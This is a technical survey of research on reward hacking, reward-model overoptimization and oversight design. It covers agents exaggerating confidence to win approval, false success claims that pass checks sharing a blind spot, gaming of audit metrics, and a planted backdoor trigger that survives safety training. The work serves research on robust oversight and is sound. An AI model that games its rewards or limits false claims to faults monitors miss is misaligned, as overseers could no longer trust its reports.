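In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan study which kinds of effort a score can induce. In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among activities, each activity raises some measured features, and the score never falls when a feature improves. A score can induce an activity only if no mix of other activities takes less effort and does at least as well on every feature. If a score of this kind can induce a given pattern of effort, some weighted sum of the features can too.

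In the running example, suppose an hour of careful reading raises the planted-fault catch rate by 1 point, and an hour spent learning what planted faults look like raises it by 2. Half an hour of that learning then raises the rate as much as an hour of careful reading, so no bonus based only on the catch rate, whatever its size or form, will get people to read carefully.

The company could add a second feature, such as performance on old changes whose real faults it already knows. If careful reading raises this feature by 1 point an hour and studying planted faults doesn't raise it at all, a weighted sum makes reading the better choice whenever the second feature has the larger weight. The company would need a new measurement, but not a more complicated formula. It would also have to know roughly how each feature is affected by each activity, including ways of gaming the score that its reviewers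 haven't discovered yet.

### Does evaluation coverage fall as AI agents gain tools?

The preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI. An AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation scores K of them. The agent gives a scored dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unscored one the weight (1 − λ)w, where w is the dimension's true importance, r is its reward and λ is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unscored dimension than it ideally should, and puts in strictly less when every dimension gets some effort.

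This proof is valid, but the loss can be small. Suppose two dimensions are equally important but only one is scored, with w = r = 1, λ = ½, and quality equal to the square root of effort. The agent puts 80% of its effort into the scored dimension instead of the ideal 50%, and total quality is 5% below its maximum. The comparison is with an ideal agent, so the theorem also doesn't show that evaluation made anything worse than it was before.

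Wang and Huang add a *distortion index*, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by its true importance. They claim that a scored dimension gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. But if r is 0.8 in this example, the scored dimension has an index of 0.9 and still gets 76% of the effort, when the ideal is 50%. The two dimensions share one budget, so the split depends on how their indices compare with each other.

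The claim about tools has a separate basis. Wang and Huang's fifth axiom is that each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair in a fixed fraction of all pairs of tools, because using one tool's output in another can go wrong in new ways. The number of dimensions therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. They also assume that the evaluation budget grows more slowly, so the share of dimensions covered tends to zero. If one pair in ten interacts and the company can run three checks per tool, coverage is at most about 50% with 100 tools and 6% with 1,000.

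The argument depends on the fixed fraction. Wang and Huang defend it by saying that combining tools would be pointless without interactions. But each tool could interact with, say, five others however many tools there are. There would then be 3.5 dimensions per tool, and three checks per tool would always cover 86% of them. Whether real toolsets look more like this is an empirical question, and Wang and Huang report no experiments.

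They anticipate the objection that one end-to-end measure could cover every interaction, and reply that a single score is only one dimension of feedback. This reply is weak because their own target is a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions, and a score that matched it would cause no distortion. A count of harmful faults that reach users covers every pair of tools without having to list them. Such a measure is hard to obtain for other reasons, mainly delay and cost.

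Even if coverage falls, the damage may not grow. Wang and Huang's proof that it does relies on distortion increasing as coverage falls, which they never establish. In the square-root example, with many dimensions and the same weights, the loss is 5% when the evaluation covers half the dimensions and 0.5% when it covers 1%. When nothing is scored, the agent follows the true weights and loses nothing. The claim that hacking becomes more severe without bound therefore needs a further assumption, such as developers putting more reward on each scored dimension as coverage shrinks.

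### Reported confidence as a request for approval

The software company might let its AI agent release a change without review whenever the agent reports enough confidence that the change is safe. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) analyse this kind of arrangement in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*. The agent knows the probability p that its change is safe and reports a number r. The company pays it for accuracy under a *proper scoring rule*, under which reporting p gives the highest expected payment. Under the Brier score, which uses squared error, misreporting lowers the expected payment by β(r − p)². The company approves the change with probability q(r), and approval is worth γ to the agent.

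The two payments conflict because exaggerating by a small amount d lowers one by βd² and raises the other, the expected value of approval, by about γq′(p)d. For small enough d the gain exceeds the loss, so some exaggeration raises the total wherever the chance of approval rises smoothly with the report. Lovén and Tarkoma credit this part to earlier work, mainly Craig Boutilier's.

Lovén and Tarkoma add that the company's best approval rule creates the problem. Under the Brier score, a straight-line rule would shift reports by a constant that the company could subtract, as long as the reports stay between 0 and 1. But they prove that a straight-line rule is never the best one when some rule can approve exactly the changes worth approving. The company therefore has a reason to choose a rule whose distortion it can't correct by subtracting a constant.

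The company can avoid this by setting the bar higher and letting the agent exaggerate. In the paper's example, the company wants to approve every change with p of at least 0.4, and γ/β is 0.09. If it approves reports of 0.4 or more, the agent will exaggerate by up to 0.3, since 0.3² = 0.09, and will get approval for changes with p as low as 0.1. If it instead approves reports of 0.7 or more, an agent with p = 0.35 would lose 0.35² = 0.1225 by reporting 0.7 and gain only 0.09, so it reports truthfully. With p = 0.5, the agent would lose only 0.2² = 0.04, so it reports 0.7 and gets approval. With the higher bar, the company approves exactly the changes with p of at least 0.4.

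Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the *reserve* and prove that it works for every strictly proper score, as long as approval is not worth too much to the agent. The reserve doesn't depend on how often the agent's changes are safe. Approval can also rise gradually, for instance in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at a report of 0.7. No gentler slope sorts the changes perfectly there, but a slightly gentler one does little harm, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope.

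The reports are still wrong. If p is spread evenly, the agent reports 0.7 for every change with a true p between 0.4 and 0.7, and 55% of those changes turn out safe. A company that measured its oversight by how well calibrated the agent's reports are would give this arrangement a lower score, although every approval decision is right.

The condition on the value of approval is restrictive when safety matters. A company that wants p to be at least 0.95 can use the Brier score only if γ/β is at most 0.05² = 0.0025, because nobody can report more than 1. A logarithmic score avoids this limit by imposing an infinite penalty on a report of 1 if the change fails. At γ/β = 0.09, its reserve is about 0.997.

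Setting the reserve also requires knowing γ/β. If the company believes it is 0.09 and it is really 0.16, a bar of 0.7 lets through changes with a p as low as 0.3. Nobody can directly look up how much a trained model values approval relative to accuracy, or be sure that the ratio stays constant. The company must also find out whether the changes it didn't approve were safe, because the agent's accuracy reward depends on that. The paper is a preprint, but the Brier case is easy to check by hand, and the doubts are more about the inputs to the paper's model than about its proofs.

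### Giving equivalent behaviour the same score

Another preprint, *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), considers audits of online platforms. A detector scores each item for harmfulness, and the platform passes if the average score of its recommendations is low enough. When two versions of the same harmful post get different scores, the platform can switch to the lower-scoring version and pass without reducing harm.

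Burnat and Davidson's repair is to sort equivalent versions into classes and give every version the highest score in its class. Switching versions then changes nothing. They prove that this is the smallest increase in scores that treats equivalent versions alike without lowering any score. If every harmful class has a score of at least α, the average score is at least α times the share of harmful content, so

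harmful share ≤ average score / α.

In their synthetic catalogue, α is 0.85, so a limit of 0.20 on the average score caps harmful content at 23.5%. With the original scores, a platform could meet a limit of 0.10 while recommending only harmful content. With the repaired scores, a platform acting in its own best interest recommended no harmful content at a limit of 0.10 and 7.4% harmful content at 0.20.

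The equivalent repair for a catch rate would be to plant each fault in several styles and count the lowest catch rate among them. Managers could then no longer improve the figure by planting faults in the easiest style. If reviewers catch a fault 90% of the time in plain code and 40% of the time in convoluted code, its catch rate would count as 40%.

The short proofs are convincing, but the classes are a problem. The auditor has to publish them in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover versions invented later, which an AI agent that writes code can produce indefinitely. A single wrong label can also defeat the bound, because the platform may put all its recommendations on the one harmful item that the auditor labelled harmless. Burnat and Davidson therefore reject average agreement between annotators as a measure of the error.

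### Paying for progress on a sealed audit

A company could instead reward improvement on a hidden set of test cases. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, propose paying a learning system the drop in its error on a fixed test set that it cannot choose or inspect, and charging it for any rise. If the error after step t is E_t, the payments add up to

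(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_{T−1} − E_T) = E₀ − E_T,

which is exactly the overall improvement.

The charges for getting worse are essential. Suppose a review team misses 30% of the faults in the sealed set, then 20%, 28% and 20% over the next three quarters. Its payments are 10, −8 and 8 points, which sum to the true improvement of 10. If the company paid only for gains, the team would collect 18 points, and could collect more by forgetting and relearning the same skill every year.

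A real test set is a finite sample, so the error measured on it differs somewhat from the error on the distribution it came from. If the difference is at most Δ for every system the process could reach, total pay exceeds true improvement by at most 2Δ, because only the first and last errors matter. For 1,000 review procedures fixed in advance and a random sample of 500 faults, the standard formula gives a 2Δ of about 21 percentage points at 95% confidence, which falls to 6.5 points with 5,000 faults. These are worst-case limits, and typical excesses would be smaller.

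Mittal and Gupta checked the algebra by computer and tested the assumptions on grid puzzles. A system trained directly on a panel of 24 test items appeared to improve by 2.39 units of log loss while its true performance worsened by 1.50. Even an attacker who saw only repeated scores opened a gap of 3.24, about twice the threshold of 1.64, so each reported score weakens a seal. Each of three defenses kept the attack below the threshold: rounding the scores, drawing fresh subsamples, and releasing a result only once.

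"Goodhart-resistant" in this preprint's title has a narrow meaning. The theorem ties pay to performance on the distribution the test cases came from, and that performance is itself a proxy. If the sealed set contains only planted faults, a team can earn its pay while neglecting unfamiliar faults.

### Three checks and a shared blind spot

Su, whose paper is also a preprint, offers a bound for combining several checks. If check k detects a false claim of success with probability s_k, and the checks fail independently, the chance that a false claim passes all of them is the product of the miss rates:

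(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃).

For example, the company might check its agent's claim that a change is safe in three ways: automated tests that miss 20% of false claims, a monitoring model that misses 30% and a human reviewer who misses 50%. Together, they miss 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3% of false claims.

Su presents the product as a limit on the *gaming rate*, the share of claimed successes that are false, but this doesn't follow. If 900 of 1,000 claims are false and 3% of false claims pass, the company accepts 27 false claims along with the 100 true ones, so 21% of the claims it accepts are false. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't gain from a false claim when a check catches it, but the penalty might only cancel the gain. The agent would then lose nothing by trying every time. To deter false claims, the company has to make the agent worse off for being caught. With a 3% pass rate, a net loss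 of a little over 3% of the gain from an undetected false claim would be enough, if the agent responds to average payoffs.

Su's simulation models detection as a single probability, so it does not test the product directly. Replacing a review based on several measures with one based on success alone raised the gaming rate only from 11.5% to 11.7%.

Independence is the fragile assumption. Suppose that one false claim in ten involves a kind of fault that none of the three checks can recognize, and that the checks fail independently on the rest. To keep the overall miss rates at 20%, 30% and 50%, the miss rates on the other nine tenths must be about 11%, 22% and 44%. The chance of passing all three is then

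0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.22 × 0.44 ≈ 0.11,

nearly four times the 3% that the product gives. Separate tests of each check would not reveal the difference, because each miss rate is the same as before. The company would have to run all three on the same false claims and count how often they fail together.

More checks of the same kind can't bring the figure below 10%, since they would share the blind spot. The figure also assumes that false claims fall into the blind spot no more often than they would by chance. Su concedes that independence fails if the agent can influence which check examines its work. Even without that influence, an agent that has learned which faults nobody recognizes can limit its false claims to those faults, and every one of them will pass.

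## Experiments that optimize a reward model against a known gold standard

Each of these proofs assumes some relationship between the proxy and the target. To find out how a real reward model behaves, an experimenter has to measure the target as well as the proxy. If the target is human approval, this means collecting many human judgements, because the effects are small and the experimenter must measure them at many levels of optimization.

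### A large model in place of the human

Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, instead of people, to label the comparisons. They treated this model as the gold standard and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Then they optimized a language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one of the smaller reward models and used the gold model to track how the target changed.

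The gold score rises smoothly and then falls when averaged over many prompts, but it changes more erratically on a single prompt. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten candidate answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, the highest-scoring answer was about a tornado, and its gold score was much lower than that of "A sponge" even though its proxy score was higher.

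### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold score R as a function of d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They shift the scores so that the initial policy gets zero. Their formulas are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, but in both, α determines the initial gain and β determines how quickly further optimization erodes it. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different ones on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the results. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training.

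To find the peaks, we set the derivatives to zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0 gives

d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β).

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The score is back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0 gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd.

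Here the score returns to zero at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL.

The following example uses invented constants: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL in nats | Candidates n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 4 | about 150 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
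| 10 | about 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 54.6 | out of reach | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 | out of reach | – | 0.00 |

Best-of-n reaches 83% of its best gold score with ten candidates, and it scores lower with 60,000 candidates than with ten. Reinforcement learning peaks at a higher KL and a higher gold score, as it did in the experiments. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL makes the two methods look much more alike.

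A developer without a gold standard sees only the proxy score, which gives no obvious sign that true performance has passed its peak. Gao and colleagues also tried to find a formula for the proxy score, but none fit well.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all sizes, and β fell as the reward model grew.

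The peak is sensitive to small changes in β because β appears in an exponent. If β in the example falls by 10%, from 0.2 to 0.18, the peak rises from 1.48 to 1.86 and moves from 54.6 nats to about 106. A developer whose estimate of β from small reward models was off by 10% would therefore misjudge the right stopping point by a factor of about two.

Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score, though the constants followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely helped, but using 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

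The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

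### How much more data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL divergence allowed. In their September 2026 paper, they argue that the best achievable gain in the target grows roughly like

√min{log M, K}.

They derive this from a simplified model. Every possible response has a target value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, so p represents how much a comparison made for one prompt helps with others. Someone chooses M pairs without knowing the values, and labels say which response in each pair is better. Any policy that uses these labels and stays within K nats of a reference policy that ignores the values can gain at most

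σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit on K holds because the values of the reference policy's choices are normally distributed. By a standard inequality, the gain is then at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit on M comes from counting the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels give no information about other responses, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt. The best of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

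Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come fairly close to this ceiling. Their method ranks a small set of responses by comparing every pair, then picks the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the set can contain about 770 responses. If all of them suit the prompt, the best is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the ceiling is 5.2. As the number of comparisons grows, the ceiling approaches √2 times what the method guarantees. The same growth rate holds with noisy labels if the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better response wins more often the further ahead it is.

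With p = 1 and σ = 1, the ceiling set by the data is:

| Comparisons M | Ceiling on the gain | Ceiling with twice as many | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 | 3.95 | 4.8% |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 5.29 | 2.6% |

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by 37%. Doubling the ceiling reached with 600 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

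Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget underuses the data, and in their view a larger one risks overoptimization. Doubling the data then justifies only 0.69 more nats. For best-of-n, where KL is close to log n − 1, this means doubling the number of candidates. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the advice gives only the budget's growth rate. The constructive result, which involves the logarithm of p√(2M), is more cautious than the ceiling and would let n grow only with the square root of the data.

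The theorem does not imply that exceeding the budget is harmful. Within the model, the ideal proxy for a response is its expected value given the labels. A policy's average score on this proxy equals its average target value, so optimizing the proxy harder cannot lower the target, and the ceiling flattens without falling. A decline has to come from something the ideal proxy lacks, such as a trained reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses.

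### Testing the law on data

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of conversations, generated 600 responses to each and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these, adding all of a prompt's comparisons together. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts, applied best-of-n and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any n.

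They then fitted the peak gold score with a + b·f(M) for four functions f. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, the share of variance explained (R²) was 0.992 for √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. √log M also fitted well for the larger proxies, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion.

The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, the difference between √log M and log M was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted better when the labels were exact. The tests covered values of log M only from 6.4 to 12.6, where its square root is nearly a straight line, so the choice of formula makes little practical difference in or near that range. Doubling the data from 300,000 would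 add about 9% of the gain from the whole 500-fold increase under √log M and 11% under log M.

The R² of 97% to 99% reported in the abstract comes from the runs with exact labels. With noisy labels, about a third of which were wrong, it was between 94.7% and 96.3%. The fits cover only how the height of the peak changes with M, so the advice on how to set K rests on the theorem. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. Their second optimization method imitates KL-penalized training by giving more weight to high-scoring responses among the 8,192 they had already generated.

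However, the law held in conditions that violated its assumptions. In the four prompts examined closely, gold scores were skewed rather than normally distributed. No response appeared in more than one of the 300 pairs per prompt, whereas the constructive proof uses comparisons of every pair in a set.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the policy itself to give the preferred response in each pair a higher probability, relative to the reference policy, than the rejected one. There may still be a proxy to overoptimize, even without a separate reward model.

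Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using DPO and two related methods. Their gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one from the dataset. Performance rose and then fell as they let the models move further from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. Runs with a loose KL limit often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

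Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact formula.

The failure is possible because comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses and two contradictory labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other the reverse. A policy that always gives the third response, which appears in neither label, fits the labels as well as one that splits its choices evenly between the first two, and no policy fits them better. Training on the comparisons can therefore move probability to responses that nobody has judged.

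### Combining several reward models

The quirks that a policy exploits in one reward model might not appear in others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement, equal to a constant λ times the variance of the five scores.

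Suppose the five models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and give another response 2.5 each. Averaging picks the first response, 3 against 2.5, even though one model may have scored it far too high. Both of the cautious rules pick the second response, which scores 2.5 under each of them. The first response's lowest score is only 2, and with λ = 0.5 the disagreement penalty reduces its average to 1.

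The experiments used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Coste and colleagues repeated them with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human raters. Over this range, the gold score did not decline under either cautious rule, but averaging still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

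Overoptimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a version that needs less, using one model with three separate output layers that each produce a score. Optimizing against it gave a gold score similar to that from three full models. The experiments also reproduced the rise and fall in gold score for an ordinary reward model, with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion.

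An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same data, so the models differed in their random starting points and the order in which they saw the comparisons. If the labels consistently favour a bad kind of response, all five models will learn to favour it, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that their scores are reliable. Three oversight checks that share a blind spot have the same weakness.

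### Retraining the reward model

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. The new labels cover the responses the policy has learned to produce, including those that exploited the old reward model.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning implies about this. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Each round earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

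d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Retraining adds the last term. Because it grows with log k, the second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining, using the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues. They labelled comparisons for 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

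Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. It also worked better than combining the old and new reward models, although some combinations came close when the reward models were larger. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, early damage persisted, and average gold scores did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

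These results show diminishing returns, as Gao and colleagues' formula predicts. But the formula assumes that each round continues from the last, which was the least successful approach in this experiment. The formula's benefit comes from keeping each round short. Wolf and colleagues instead ran a fixed number of training steps in every round, so the policy could go well past its peak before the next reward model arrived, which may explain the poor result.

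### A gold standard that is itself a model

With a gold model, researchers can vary the size of the reward model, the amount of data or the optimization pressure while holding everything else fixed. They can therefore show that stronger optimization caused the gold score to fall and compare remedies under the same conditions, both of which are rarely possible with field data.

The gold model is itself a stand-in for what people want. In the riddle about holes and water, the answer that the proxy scored highest among 30,000 candidates described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability". The gold model scored it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the answer "sponge", so by the experiment's standard the extra optimization improved the answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people's labels may also differ from their actual intent, a second source of overoptimization that their design leaves out.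 They add that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to people.

The proxies in these experiments go wrong because they are small or were trained on too little data or on randomly flipped labels. The curves alone do not show whether heavy-tailed error or another kind caused the decline. More importantly, no one involved has a reason to deceive, and scoring the gold model does not change its standards.

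In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) distinguishes three quantities that are equal when the gold model defines the target. Observed alignment is the score on the usual evaluation, audited alignment also counts the failures found by an additional audit, and true alignment also counts the failures that nobody has found. Suppose developers have corrected 90 failures and ten others remain hidden. Observed alignment is then 100%. If an audit finds eight of the ten, audited alignment is 90/98, or about 92%, while true alignment is 90%. An audit without false alarms can therefore overestimate true alignment but never underestimate it.

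In preregistered measurements published in October 2026, Canale tested how much training models of different sizes need to reach a fixed safety target. For one type of text classifier, the computing power needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. In a pilot with language models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponents were −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. The result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was inconclusive.

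These measurements include no curves of proxy against gold scores, so they do not test the overoptimization formulas. But one result bears on the limits of correction. Canale planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in the models. Training that targeted the known trigger quickly removed the behaviour, but safety training done without knowledge of the trigger failed at four of five model sizes.

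### Audit labels for an oversight score

Suppose the software company builds a score that predicts which of two review procedures stops more of the harmful faults. It trains the score on audits in which experts examine the released code and decide which procedure did better. M could stand for the number of audited comparisons, and K for how far the company moves from its usual mix of procedures when it uses the score to choose among them. This is an inference from the work on reward models, since Aouad and colleagues did not study oversight.

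As in the earlier invented example, suppose procedures catch 70% of real faults on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Assume also that catch rates are normally distributed, audits are free of errors and procedures suit every kind of change, so that p = 1. With 200 comparisons, the company can rank 20 procedures by comparing every pair, and the best of them would catch about 79% on average. Doubling the comparisons to 400 would let it rank 28, and the best of those would catch about 80%, a gain of less than one point.

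The company could do better by choosing each comparison based on the results of earlier ones. A knockout tournament needs only 200 error-free comparisons to find the best of 201 procedures, and that procedure would catch about 84%. Aouad and colleagues' model requires all pairs to be chosen in advance, and they leave adaptive choice to future work. Planted faults could also help, because they provide information that the audits do not.

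The calculation treats the experts' verdict as the target, so more audits would not help with unfamiliar faults that the experts themselves overlook.

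## Experiments on scores of guidance quality

Most developers lack the resources to train a policy against every reward model they consider and check each result, so they usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public leaderboard for this accuracy, using pairs in which one response is worse for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement. Accuracy is a useful score of guidance quality only if more accurate reward models produce better policies.

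### What accuracy should predict

If a reward model's score is the target plus independent normal error, accuracy determines the outcome of best-of-n. Let ρ be the correlation between score and target, and θ the angle whose cosine is ρ. For two random responses, the difference in score and the difference in target then have opposite signs with probability θ/180°, so

accuracy = 1 − θ/180°.

Best-of-n with this reward model achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from selecting directly on the target. This fraction is 45% when the model's accuracy is 65%, 71% when it is 75%, and 95% when it is 90%.

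Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts this fraction for trained models. They trained ten reward models on preference data in which they had flipped different shares of the labels. Each reward model took a turn as the gold standard with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimized a language model against the proxy and against the gold standard with the same settings, and compared the gains in gold score. (The paper calls the resulting fraction "policy regret", although a higher value is better.)

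The correlation between accuracy and the fraction was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.64 under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. With one gold standard, the gold score hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy. The ten reward models differed only in the amount of random label noise in their training data, so the experiment leaves out most of the ways real reward models differ.

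### Equal accuracy, different outcomes

The formula fails when a reward model's errors are concentrated among the best or the worst responses. Suppose the software company's agent can write seven equally likely versions of a change, worth 1 to 7, and the company releases the version that best-of-n selects. Reward model A reverses the order of the four worst versions but ranks the rest correctly. Reward model B gives the worst version the highest score but ranks the other six correctly. Each gets 6 of the 21 possible pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 71%.

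| Versions drawn n | Average value with A | Average value with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.73 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 5.81 | 3.83 |
| 16 | 6.91 | 1.50 |

A's mistakes hardly matter because the company rarely releases a version from the bottom four. B's mistake does more harm with every extra draw, as with the spiked proxy that Cross and colleagues constructed. The company could tell A from B by comparing each reward model's top-scoring version with the other six, because A would get all six comparisons right and B would get all six wrong.

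Wen and colleagues also found that which test pairs are most predictive depends on the optimization method. Accuracy predicted the outcome of best-of-n best on pairs of a middling and a poor response, while pairs of a good and a middling response worked better for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring outputs. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation only slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO.

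### Leaderboard scores and trained policies

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the link on a much more varied set of reward models. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They also had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from the same language model on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores and their average results on these tasks correlated at 0.87.

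Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had a different base model from the policy's. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

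Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured the outcome with human votes. They used nine high-ranking reward models to label responses to 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a copy of one language model on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the results. The trained models scored between 1172 and 1216, and four of the nine scored below the untrained model's 1178, although the margins of error overlap.

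Accuracy on human preferences predicted these scores best, with a correlation of about 0.77. The RewardBench score correlated negatively with them. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the scores slightly better than its average accuracy, possibly because training can exploit any weak area. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) uses this kind of result to argue for leaderboards designed to expose shortcomings.

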